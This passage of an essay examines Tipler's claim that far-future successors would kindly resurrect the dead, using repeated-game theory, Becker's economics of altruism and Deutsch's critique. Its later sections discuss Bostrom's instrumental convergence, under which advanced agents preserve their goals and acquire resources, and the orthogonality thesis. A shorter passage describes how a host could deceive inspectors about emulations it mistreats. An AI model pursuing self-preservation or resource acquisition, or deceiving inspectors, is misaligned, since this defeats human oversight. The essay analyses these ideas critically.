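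The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew of it before anyone published it. It depends on the lowest payoff that the other players can hold a player to, even when that player responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the player's reservation value. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent always defects can get 1 by also defecting. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their reservation value can be an equilibrium. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's version also requires that the players' payoffs not be too closely tied together.

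The basic proof relies on the threat of punishment. Suppose an arrangement gives a player *v* in each round. A player who breaks it gets at most *M* once, and the others then hold that player to the reservation value *m* for ever. Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good when *v* ≥ (1 − δ)*M* + δ*m*, or equivalently when δ ≥ (*M* − *v*)/(*M* − *m*). For mutual cooperation, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, as before. The threat can support any *v* above *m* if δ is close enough to 1.

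It therefore supports very unfair arrangements too. Suppose the agreed pattern has Row always cooperate, while Column repeatedly defects for three rounds and then cooperates for two. Row averages 1.2 points a round and Column averages 4.2. If either player departs from the pattern, both defect forever. When δ is 0.95, neither player can gain by departing, so Row accepts exploitation because the alternative is 1 point a round.

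A long future therefore allows cooperation but doesn't by itself give us reason to expect it. As Rasmusen (1992) summarises the folk theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin also examine games of fixed length in which each player suspects that the other may be slightly "crazy", meaning committed to some strategy regardless of the consequences. This suspicion can keep players cooperating until near the end, but a theorist can support any of the same range of outcomes by choosing the kind of craziness. To predict that successors will be kind, Tipler would need to know more about them than how patient they are.

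### Mistakes, cycles and exploitation

One way to choose among equilibria is to let strategies compete and see which survive. Nowak and Sigmund did this with simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and players sometimes made mistakes. Mistakes are a serious problem for tit for tat because if one of two players using it defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident breaks the pattern. Over a long game with occasional errors, all four outcomes of a round become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round rather than 3. The other player would do better to keep cooperating after the first mistake whenever δ is above 2/3, the same range in which tit for tat is stable.

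Defectors took over these populations at first. A small number of players close to tit for tat then displaced them, and a more forgiving strategy called generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player defects, later replaced those players. If generous tit for tat forgives a fraction *g* of defections, a patient player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3*g*)/2 points against it. This is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation when *g* is above 1/3, so the strategy can safely forgive at most a third of defections. Sigmund told *Discover* magazine that he did not want to suggest such generous cooperation was "the usual thing".

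Generosity can also make cooperation unstable. When everybody is cooperating, players who cooperate unconditionally do at least as well as those prepared to retaliate, so their numbers can grow. Defectors can then return and exploit them. Once defectors are mostly meeting one another, a few reciprocators can start to spread, and the cycle begins again.

In a mailing-list message, *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, Sandberg (1998) called the economic and game-theoretic step "the weak part" of Tipler's theory, though not a bad argument. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the brain-emulation roadmap, objected that infinite time allows infinitely many of these cycles between altruism and selfishness, so the universe need never settle into the lasting kindness that Tipler predicts.

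The cycles continue only if new strategies keep appearing and players keep losing their readiness to retaliate, and successors who understood this might take care to stay ready. Even so, Tipler needs the resurrected to be safe for ever, and a single selfish era could erase them. He could reply that a kinder era would resurrect them again, but it could not undo what they had suffered in between.

Nowak and Sigmund later found a strategy that resists this decay. They call it Pavlov and report simulations of it in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). A Pavlov player repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3, and changes it after getting 1 or 0. Suppose one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake. That player gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

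Pavlov also exploits unconditional cooperators. If a Pavlov player defects against one by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and so keeps out the defectors who would follow them. The population therefore stays cooperative partly because its members exploit anyone who never retaliates. The resurrected would be at risk in such a population because they could not retaliate.

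Pavlov's success depends on the details of the game. With the payoffs used here, a permanent defector playing against Pavlov gets 5 and 1 alternately. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but is worth slightly more to anyone who discounts the future, because the 5 comes first. Patient players can remove this advantage by being slightly slower to resume cooperation after mutual defection. According to *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pavlov wins only when players move at the same time, while generous tit for tat wins when they take turns. Nobody knows the game's many parameters for civilisations at the end of the universe, and Brembs (1996) concluded in a review of the field, *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, that changing any of them changes the outcome.

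### Extortion between players

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. These strategies are called zero-determinant strategies. Some are fair or even generous, but others are extortionate. An extortioner ensures that its gain above the 1 point from mutual defection is always some multiple, χ, of its opponent's gain.

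Suppose χ is 3. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with the following probabilities, depending on what happened in the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

An opponent gets its highest possible score against the extortioner by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.9 points, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.7. The extortioner gains about 2.7 points over mutual defection, three times the opponent's 0.9. The opponent can deny the extortioner this gain by refusing to cooperate, but it then gives up its own gain too.

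Extortion works poorly between extortioners, because each insists on three times the other's gain and both end up with 1 point. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in 2013 that, for this reason, extortion does not last in reasonably large populations, although it can help cooperation get started. Extortioners persisted in very small populations, which might matter if only a few great powers survive into the far future. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, their rankings varied widely, and a generous one came first.

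These results suggest that extortion is not the natural outcome of every long relationship, but they also weaken the link between cooperation and goodwill. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) argues that such strategies change the problem from how cooperation emerges to how to control other agents. An opponent that learns from its payoffs may end up cooperating fully with someone who is exploiting it, and an observer who saw only that cooperation might wrongly infer goodwill between the players.

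### An emulation at its host's mercy

In the games discussed so far, each player could hurt the other by defecting. An emulation can't hurt its host this way. The host can erase it, torment it, or rewind it and start again, and nothing the emulation does can prevent this.

The emulation's reservation value is therefore the worst experience the host can create. The folk theorem supports any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their reservation value, and almost any life, even a miserable one, gives the emulation more than that. So the minimum the theorem guarantees does not protect someone who can be made to suffer without limit.

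The host, by contrast, can always get *H*, the most it could get by treating the emulation exactly as it likes, if nothing the emulation does affects it. The host will therefore get *H* in every equilibrium, and the emulation's treatment depends entirely on what the host prefers. The emulation may live happily if the host enjoys its company, but if the host has even a slight use for its suffering, no amount of patience on either side will help, because the emulation cannot punish the host in later rounds.

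If an emulation had something to offer, such as knowledge of its own century, it could refuse to cooperate unless the host treated it well. But the host could threaten it with something far worse than losing a conversation, or rewind it and try different questions until it talked. This is more dangerous than being exploited in the prisoner's dilemma, where the weaker player can defect and be sure of at least the payoff from mutual defection.

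Axelrod's own examples show that reciprocity weakens when one partner loses power. Caesar explained that Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought his position was hopeless. When a manufacturer is about to go bankrupt, even its best customers start finding reasons not to pay, because they no longer expect to need it. An emulation would start out without the ability to reward or punish others that Pompey and the manufacturer were losing.

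*Game Theory of the Immortals* describes a similar problem between equals. Immortal players have less reason to cooperate if one can kill or imprison the other, ensuring that they never meet again as equals. Tipler's endless future therefore encourages cooperation only among successors who can't get rid of one another.

### Whether third parties would protect it

The best reply is that other civilisations might refuse to deal with anyone who mistreats emulations, even if the emulation can't punish its host. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, meaning that how one individual treats a second affects how a third treats the first. A kennel owner who beats the dogs has nothing to fear from them, but may lose customers if word gets out.

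This reply goes beyond Axelrod's model, which deliberately left out such reputations. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a condition under which reputation can sustain cooperation. Suppose helping someone costs *c* and gives them a benefit *b*. Helpful players help strangers unless they know them to be selfish, and they recognise a selfish player with probability *q*. A helpful player gains *b* − *c* from each pair of encounters, one giving help and one receiving it. A selfish player gives no help and receives it only when unrecognised, so it gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better when *q* exceeds *c*/*b*.

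A similar calculation applies to the host. If it gives up 1 unit by treating an emulation well, and would lose 20 units of trade if its cruelty were exposed, it should behave well whenever the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. The threat of lost trade could therefore protect the weak even when detection is unreliable, as long as the host would lose much more from exposure than from treating them well. But this protection depends on three assumptions that ordinary reciprocity between two players doesn't need.

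The neighbours must be able to see what happens inside the host's computers. Torment inside a simulation need not produce any visible sign outside it. A host could show inspectors a pleasant simulation while running another elsewhere, or edit the emulations' memories before the inspectors question them. Inspection might still work if the host gave its neighbours permanent access to its machines, but a host with something to hide would have good reason to refuse. The neighbours would then have to treat refusal as evidence of guilt, and agree on how much privacy an innocent host could expect.

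The neighbours must also agree that mistreating emulations is wrong. In Nowak's model, selfish players refuse to help others who could themselves have helped someone. Excluding the selfish players protects the system of mutual help that everybody uses. Emulations contribute nothing to that system, so successors could maintain it while ignoring how anyone treats emulations. Hosts might prefer a rule that each civilisation may do as it likes with its own simulations, since every host would benefit from being left alone. Either this rule or a rule against mistreatment could be stable if everyone expected the others to follow it. Indirect reciprocity can enforce a norm of kindness to the weak, but it does not explain why successors would adopt that norm rather than one of leaving each other alone.

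Finally, the neighbours must be willing to punish. A neighbour that refuses to trade with a cruel host loses the benefits of the trade, so each would rather leave the punishing to the others. Fudenberg and Maskin study this problem because a threat doesn't deter anyone if nobody wants to carry it out. In one of their examples, the punisher loses 2 points a round while the offender gets 0. The punisher will go through with it only under threat of a longer punishment, which others must in turn be willing to inflict. If players discount the future, these threats eventually stop working, because the extra rounds of punishment matter too little to them.

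Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for groups of three or more is to reward those who carry out the punishment. The group must be able to do this without also rewarding the offender. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that this is impossible if the punisher and the offender have identical payoffs. Tipler's successors come close to having identical payoffs, because they must all steer the collapse together and will all die if they fail. They could not safely exclude a cruel host from that work. They could still withhold other things the host values, such as trade or knowledge, but only if they cared enough about its emulations to accept the resulting losses.

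## From cooperation among equals to care for the powerless

A cruel host's neighbours will accept losses for the sake of its emulations only if they care about those emulations. Tipler needs successors who care in this way, but he relies on Axelrod's results about how players behave to reach altruism as Becker defines it, which depends on what they value. Players with very different values can behave in the same way, so Axelrod's results don't show that the successors would care.

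### Becker's definition in symbols

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, put other people's welfare into a person's utility function. Suppose *U* is A's utility, *x* is what A consumes, and *V* is B's utility. A is an altruist towards B if *U* rises when *V* rises and *x* stays the same. The simplest function of this kind is *U* = *x* + α*V*, where α is the weight A puts on B's welfare. This weight is positive if A is an altruist towards B and zero if A is indifferent to B.

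Now suppose A can do B a favour that costs A an amount *c* and gives B a benefit *b*. If B is likely to return the favour, A also expects a future gain worth *R*. A will help when

α*b* + *R* > *c*.

Suppose, for example, that a successor loses 10 by lending computers to a neighbour, who gains 40 and will later do favours worth 15 in return. A successor with an α of 0.5 will lend them, because 0.5 × 40 + 15 is more than 10, and so will one with an α of zero, because 15 is more than 10. But if the one who needs help is a dead predecessor, *R* is zero, and only the successor with an α of 0.5 will help.

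Tipler's remark that cooperation generally goes with altruism may be true of human beings. People forget favours and move away, so someone who reliably helps their friends probably cares about them at least a little. But Tipler's successors expect to deal with one another for ever, which makes *R* very large. If his argument works, they will all cooperate whether or not they care about anyone, so we can't tell from their cooperation which of them do.

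Becker recognised that giving to charity does not always show concern for the recipients, since people may give to win acclaim or avoid scorn. He sets those cases aside to study givers who want to improve the recipients' lives.

His definition is also much less demanding than the selfless love Tipler equates it with. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, points out that anything short of complete egoism satisfies it, so an altruist may put nearly all the weight on their own consumption. A successor with an α of one in a billion would count as an altruist, but would let a predecessor suffer terribly to avoid a trivial loss.

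The definition also covers only one way of caring. Becker's altruist wants for other people whatever they want for themselves, so Pollak prefers to call such preferences "deferential". A wife who wants her husband to go jogging when he would rather watch television may love him, but her preferences are not deferential. A successor might care about us in the same way, and give us lives that it thinks are good for us. Tipler himself expects the Omega Point to guide flawed people towards perfection, even if some of them resist for ever.

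### What Becker assumes and what he derives

In his analysis of the family, Becker assumes that one person cares about another and works out how the caring person will behave. For example, a husband who cares about his wife will give her money until another dollar spent by her adds no more to his utility than another dollar spent by him. The analysis does not show who will care about others.

Becker argues that we can expect spouses to care about each other because people are more likely to marry someone they care about than someone similar whom they don't. But no such process matches the dead with successors who care about them.

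His most surprising result is the "rotten kid" theorem, which holds that if the head of a family cares about all its members and gives them all money, even a selfish member will act in the interest of the whole family. Suppose a parent earns 200, a son and daughter earn 50 each, and the parent's gifts leave all three with 100. The son could gain 10 by doing something that costs his sister 40. Family income would then fall from 300 to 270, and the parent would adjust the gifts so that everyone ended up with 90. The son doesn't do it because he would end up 10 worse off.

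The parent doesn't need to punish him or even know what he did. Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent only has to see how well off each child is and share out the money accordingly. Friedman also shows that the theorem does not rule out all cruelty. A boy will still kick his sister if he would pay more for the pleasure than the kick costs her in money terms.

In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) proves the result under strict conditions. The head must be rich enough to give something to everyone, must want each member to have more when the family has more, and must decide on the gifts after the others have acted. If the parent in the example earned only 60, the theorem would fail. If the son did no harm, everyone would have about 53 after the gifts. If he harmed his sister, he would have 60 and she would have 10, and the parent could not take money back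 from him. The parent and daughter would share their combined 70 equally, leaving them with 35 each, and the son would be about 7 better off.

The theorem can also fail when the children care about how they spend their time. A son who enjoys leisure more when he has money might take too much time off work, because this makes the parent's gifts benefit him more and so leads the parent to give more. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, found that an altruist who acts last gets her preferred outcome only if selfish people cannot manipulate how much it costs her to make them better off in this way. Bergstrom notes that the theorem can also fail when people can choose between consuming now and later, or face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house.

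Tipler applies the theorem to the afterlife. He argues that because the Omega Point will provide for everyone, even people who hate each other will have an interest in behaving well. He suggests that a resurrected Hitler could come to love Jews, and a resurrected Stalin could come to love the kulaks. Some of Bergstrom's conditions would hold better there than in any human family, since the Omega Point would own everything and could always act last. But the theorem assumes that the head of the family already cares about the others, so it cannot explain why the Omega Point would care about anyone. It also predicts only that selfish people will act as if they loved the others. Tipler cites Axelrod to support the further claim that their hatred would turn into love, but Axelrod also studied only how players behave.

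A malicious head would have just as much control. If one prisoner secretly fed another, the head could notice that the second prisoner was less miserable and impose a new hardship to offset the improvement.

### Whether altruism could pay for itself

Becker later tried to explain where altruism comes from. Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, describes an example from a 1976 paper in which an egoist could gain $800 by doing something that costs an altruist $5,000. The egoist holds back because the altruist would respond by giving him less. The altruist therefore keeps $5,000 that a selfish person in the same position would have lost. If caring about others brings such rewards, natural selection might favour it.

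This argument works only if the altruist's gifts are large compared with what the egoist could gain. Collins observes that in a group of ten with one altruist, each egoist's share of the gifts would probably be too small to matter. The altruist must also judge other people's welfare correctly. The economist Gordon Tullock objected that an egoist could stop working and collect more in gifts than the lost wages were worth to him. In *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, Collins (2013) reports Becker's reply that he was explaining altruism towards relatives and close neighbours, not towards people a thousand miles away.

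Dead predecessors are even further from being a successor's equals. They cannot choose not to rob it so that it keeps giving them gifts, because they can do nothing until it revives them and only what it permits afterwards. A successor saves nothing by caring about them.

Biologists have a better-established explanation of altruism, which uses a similar-looking calculation. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely related the two are, not how much either cares about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists count costs and benefits in offspring and ignore intentions. The value of *r* is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. It halves with each further generation,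 so for an ancestor ten generations back it is about 1 in 1,000. Help also can't increase the number of offspring a dead ancestor has.

Kindness that evolved among living relatives might still extend to the dead by accident. Friedman mentions that our kindness to strangers may be an evolutionary error of this sort, left over from a time when most people we met were kin. Successors could have inherited a similar error from us. That would give them an α above zero, but neither Becker's theory nor Hamilton's rule gives any reason to expect it to last.

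### Cheap kindness and cheap cruelty

If we can't show that successors will care very much, perhaps they will need to care only a little. A successor that gets nothing back from a predecessor will resurrect them if α*b* > *c*, that is, if α > *c*/*b*. Suppose a resurrected life is worth 1,000 to the person who lives it and costs the successor 10 to provide. The successor's α must then be above 0.01. If the cost falls to 0.01, α need only be above 0.00001. The required α approaches zero as the cost does, so the argument would work for any positive α, however small. This is the most appealing part of Tipler's case.

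It does nothing for a successor whose α is zero, because zero times any benefit is zero. Perfect indifference doesn't require the kind of precision needed to make a table exactly a metre long. The beetle-cataloguer described earlier has an α of zero simply because its utility function contains nothing about predecessors, and it could use even the smallest computer to catalogue beetles.

An indifferent successor might still resurrect people for research, as Tipler's fourth premise suggests. In that case *R* stands for the value of what the successor learns, which may run out long before the resurrected people want to die.

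α can also be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls behaviour malicious when it expresses a desire to harm others simply for the sake of harming them. If a successor's α is −0.005, it gains 5 from inflicting a harm of 1,000, and it will do so whenever this costs less than 5. When the cost of computing falls far enough for a slightly kind successor to create a paradise, it has also fallen far enough for a slightly cruel one to create a hell.

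Tipler comes close to admitting this when he says that doing good will take hardly more resources than doing evil. He treats this as a reason to expect good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". But if good and evil take about the same resources, that is no reason to expect one over the other, so his conclusion depends entirely on the chooser being good.

Sandberg raised a similar objection. He accepted that if successors have many different goals, some altruist among them might well resurrect us. But he did not find this very reassuring, because selfish or sadistic beings could also resurrect us and keep us in an eternal hell.

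How worried we should be depends on how many successors are kind or cruel, and on what they control. Suppose that of 100 successors, 10 are kind, 89 are indifferent and 1 is cruel. Together their computers could run a million emulated lives at once. The kind and cruel successors each devote 1 per cent of their computing power to the dead, and the indifferent ones devote none.

| Who controls the computers | Happy lives | Tormented lives |
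|---|---|---|
| All 100 equally | 1,000 | 100 |
| The cruel one has half, and the other 99 share the rest equally | 505 | 5,000 |
| One kind successor has everything | 10,000 | 0 |
| One indifferent successor has everything | 0 | 0 |
| The cruel successor has everything | 0 | 10,000 |

In the first case there are ten happy lives for every tormented one. If a tormented life is more than ten times as bad as a happy life is good, the dead would be better off on the whole if nobody revived them. Making computers ten times cheaper would not change this, because there would be ten times as many lives of both kinds.

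The second case has the same mixture of characters, but the tormented outnumber the happy by about ten to one. An obsessive could produce a similar result without owning more than anyone else. If the cruel successor in the first case spent all its computing power on torment instead of 1 per cent, there would be 10,000 tormented lives.

The last three cases matter most for Tipler, because he expects a single collective mind to decide what happens to the dead. If each of the 100 successors were equally likely to end up in sole charge, the average number of happy and tormented lives would be the same as in the first case. But there would be an 89 per cent chance that nobody is revived, a 10 per cent chance of paradise and a 1 per cent chance of hell.

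Several successors might also revive the same person. A kind successor could then give that person a happy life, but this would not help a copy running on a cruel successor's computers.

### What else a kind successor could do with its computers

So far, this report has treated the cost of resurrection as the cost of computing. But the true cost of using a computer is its opportunity cost, meaning whatever else its owner could have done with it. Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, finds it hard to see why the owners of the computers would want to emulate people who had actually lived. Even kind owners could choose to help other people instead.

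Suppose a given amount of computing power could support either one resurrected person with 100 units of lifetime welfare or 1.2 newly designed beings with 150 units each, for a total of 180. It could support more new beings because the successor would not have to reconstruct anyone's past, and each would have more welfare because the successor could give them a greater capacity for happiness. A successor that cares equally about everyone's welfare will create the new beings instead of resurrecting the dead. It would choose resurrection only if it instead gave the dead person's welfare at least 1.8 times as much weight.

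Cheaper computing doesn't strengthen the case for resurrecting the dead over creating new beings. If the price falls to a thousandth, the successor can run a thousand times as many resurrected people, but also a thousand times as many new beings, and the new beings are still the better use of each computer. Tipler argues that the Omega Point could fully satisfy human desires because they are finite. This adds to the difficulty, because finite desires limit both the resources needed to make us happy and the good a successor could do by reviving us as we were.

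A benevolent successor might have a special reason to favour the dead. Some philosophers hold that creating a happy being does not benefit it, because it would not otherwise have existed to miss anything. People who have already lived, however, often wanted to go on living, and many suffered injustices that a successor might want to put right. A successor that thought this way could give the dead far more than 1.8 times the weight. But it would also have to believe that an emulation is the person who died. If it thought of emulations as new people with old memories, it would have no reason to prefer them to happier new people without such memories.

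The dead could also benefit if the successor grew less interested in creating new beings as their number increased. A rich enough successor might then create all the new beings it wanted and still have computers to spare for the dead, whose number is limited. If it valued the trillionth new being as much as the first, it would never reach that point, no matter how rich it became.

Tipler can reply that the Omega Point will never have to choose, because it will have infinite computing power. He compares the Omega Point to Tristram Shandy, who takes two years to write about the first two days of his life. Bertrand Russell pointed out that if Shandy lived for ever, he could still write about every day. The Omega Point could likewise postpone resurrecting the dead without running out of time to do it. But infinite time doesn't ensure that the Omega Point will resurrect everyone. An immortal Shandy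 who found his childhood dull could write for ever about his later years instead.

Opportunity cost also applies to cruelty, because a sadist with a choice of victims might prefer to design new ones that could suffer more than we can. That would make our own torment less likely, but the new victims would suffer instead.

### Whether cooperative successors would restrain the cruel

Tipler's defenders can answer the comparison with cruelty by pointing out that societies punish people for being cruel and not for being kind. As computing gets cheaper, cruelty takes fewer resources, but the expected penalty stays the same. If a successor would gain 5 from tormenting someone, a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 is enough to deter it, even if the computing is free. Kind successors face no penalty, and their kindness also takes fewer resources over time. A society with some kind members and a working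 system of punishment could therefore end up with many happy emulations and few tormented ones.

This is a serious defence, because it doesn't require every successor to be kind. Some evidence from human behaviour also supports it. Becker treats malice as a taste that people give up other things to satisfy, and predicts that they will do less harm when they have to give up more. He cites evidence that assaults and murders are less common where conviction is more likely and punishment is heavier. He also quotes Adam Smith, who thought that most people seldom feel malice and that prudence usually restrains them when they do. Thorstein Veblen was less optimistic. He thought that the desire to outdo other people could never be satisfied.

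But these examples mostly concern people who live under the same laws as their victims, or who might suffer revenge. A society can protect its members well and still abandon non-members. Romans cooperated on an enormous scale while their law allowed masters to kill their slaves. The powerful do sometimes protect people who cannot force them to. In the second century AD, after Romans had kept slaves for centuries, the emperor Antoninus Pius made it a crime to kill one's own slave without cause.

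The defence therefore lets Tipler assume less kindness, but he still has to explain why successors would extend their protection to emulations.

The argument from cooperation also requires more than one successor. Near the end of Tipler's universe, the collective mind would have no neighbours to punish it. Tipler says this mind will not let the resurrected do evil to one another, because that would contradict its love for them. If it did not love them, nobody else could stop it from doing evil to them.

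## Whether the motives of far more advanced minds can be predicted

If nobody can restrain the collective mind at the end of Tipler's universe, the fate of the dead depends on what it wants. In *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1997) argued that nobody today can know what it will want. He made this criticism even though he accepted Tipler's physics. Writing before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, he thought the Omega Point theory deserved to be the prevailing account of the future until someone refuted it.

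Deutsch also agreed that successors could resurrect the dead, and suggested that they might think it wrong not to rescue us, because our lives would seem terribly harsh by their standards. But he separated the physics from the story about what successors will do, which depends on several further assumptions. Even if each assumption is plausible, he wrote, the story is no more than "informed speculation". For example, if each of Tipler's six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent.

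### The mile-high cathedral

Deutsch imagines a master builder from the age of the great cathedrals who happens to foresee today's building technology correctly. The builder would know that we could build a mile-high cathedral with a smaller share of our wealth than he needed for a modest one, and he would confidently predict that such cathedrals would exist by the year 2000. He would be wrong about our preferences, because some of his firmest assumptions about human motives became obsolete within a few centuries, and far more time separates us from the earliest possible resurrection.

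Tipler replied in comments he inserted into an online copy of the chapter. He thinks a mile-high cathedral is still too expensive. No government or company had built a mile-high tower, although it would bring enormous prestige and dictators such as Saddam Hussein had billions to spend on monuments. He predicts that someone will eventually build the cathedral, possibly the resurrected builder himself, as a cheap hobby.

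Tipler may well be right about the mile. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is 828 metres tall, just over half a mile. But Deutsch could have chosen a lower cathedral. Ulm Minster in Germany, the world's tallest church for more than a century, is about 161 metres tall. The Burj Khalifa is about five times that height, and its developers filled it with flats, offices and a hotel. If the master builder had predicted an 800-metre cathedral, he would still have been wrong, and not because we lacked the money or skill to build one.

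The suggestion about the hobby assumes that resurrection happens, which is the point in dispute. But it does show that such a prediction would come true if somebody who still wanted the thing lived long enough to have the means to do it. People who lived until resurrection became possible might well want their own parents back. This would help the recently dead more than medieval peasants, whom nobody alive remembers.

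### What Popper's argument rules out

Deutsch bases a general conclusion on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences history, and that because we cannot predict this growth by rational methods, we cannot predict how history will go. To support the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, Popper says that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). This is because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

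Mises Wire objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. A professor would be correct to tell students that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. People have made so many surprising discoveries that we have good reason to expect more, but this is evidence from experience, not a logical proof. Popper's argument also allows us to know some things about the future. For example, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

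Tipler could use this gap, since the mathematics of repeated games will not change however much successors learn. But we can use it to predict what players will do only if we know what they want, and new knowledge can change what they want. Similarly, Deutsch's master builder could safely have predicted that we would still use right angles, but he could not have worked out from this what we would build with them.

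Deutsch says that no attempt to foretell large-scale developments can be reliable, which may seem to rule out several predictions of his own. He expects people near the Omega Point to reject religious faith, not to want to be worshipped, and to go on arguing about morality for as long as they exist. He expects them to keep steering the collapse because they will gain an infinite future by doing so. He also thinks their culture will presumably be "peaceful and benevolent beyond our wildest dreams".

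Some of these predictions are better supported than others. Anyone with almost any future goal has a reason to keep the universe habitable. Endless disagreement is a reasonable guess if, as Deutsch believes, knowledge grows only through mistakes and criticism. But he gives no comparable reason to expect benevolence, which he says Tipler cannot foresee. His objection is sound if it applies only to predictions that depend on what our successors value for its own sake, and it then applies equally to a pessimist who is sure that they will ignore us.

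Some of Tipler's admirers accept that we can't predict the motives of far more advanced minds. Giulio Prisco, writing for the think tank IEET, hopes that future technology will copy the dead into the future, but he doesn't think we can take seriously any present speculation about the motives of people millions of years more advanced than we are. The possibility of resurrection is enough for him. Tipler wanted to show that it will probably happen, so he had to make some claim about motives.

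### Goals that serve almost any purpose

Successors would steer the collapse for many different reasons. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, will tend to share certain instrumental goals, which they pursue as means. Almost any agent, whether it wants to catalogue beetles or compose music, can achieve more if it survives, keeps its present final goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gathers resources.

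We can therefore predict some things about successors without knowing what they value. Tipler's first and fourth premises, about cooperating and studying the past to survive, are such predictions. But Bostrom's list does not include the welfare of people who can neither help nor hinder the successors, and two of his observations imply that these people's position is even worse.

In formal models of decision-making, information that will never affect a decision has no value, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. Successors therefore have an instrumental reason to study a dead person only while one of their choices depends on what they might learn.

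The other is that an indifferent successor with vast computing power might never have any to spare for us, however small the share we needed. Bostrom imagines a similar case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep going if it had no better use for the resources.

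Bostrom also describes how cooperation could lead to a real change in an agent's values. An agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. But if others can inspect its goals, it may lose good deals because they can see that it would cheat whenever it could gain by cheating. It could then make keeping its agreements a final goal and let the others check that it had done so. Unlike the garage owner, it would keep its word even when it had nothing to gain. This connects conduct to motive better than Axelrod's results do. However, the goal its partners would have reason to demand is one that protected them, and they would have reason to extend that protection to the dead only if they already cared about the dead.

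There are two other ways to predict what an advanced mind will want. If we know what goals its designers intended, and they were competent, we can expect it to have those goals. If it began as an emulation of a human brain, it may have inherited that human's motives. Both methods could support a prediction of kindness, because they start from people whose values we know something about. But Bostrom warns that the copying process, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt inherited values. Tipler's argument would require those values to last through billions of years of such changes.

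### Whether greater knowledge brings moral agreement

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligent mind might want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, Tipler can't count on sufficiently intelligent beings to discover kindness for themselves if they don't inherit it.

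Bostrom finds some support in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could be superb at planning and lack whatever is needed to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

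The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist, but this doesn't tell us how common they would be. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticises people for inferring from this possibility the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation will have almost nothing to do with each other. The thesis is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it does not show that the two are unrelated in practice.

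Some writers expect more advanced minds to be more moral. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) suggests that ethics and empathy grow as the networks that hold civilisations together become more complex. Deutsch believes that morality is real and that reason can settle any moral dispute, although new disputes will always replace it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer a more detailed reason for doubting the orthogonality thesis. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goals one has. But a mind with general intelligence, like ours, could also think about its goals. A child brought up to count grains of sand might one day wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligent mind with our general abilities could not do the same.

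This is a fair point about what successors could do, but it doesn't establish which goals they would end up with. A mind has to judge its goals by some standard. A mind that judges its goals by how well they serve its present ones will usually keep them. If it uses another standard, we need to know what that is. Müller and Cannon do not claim that more intelligent beings automatically become more ethical, and their argument would not support that.

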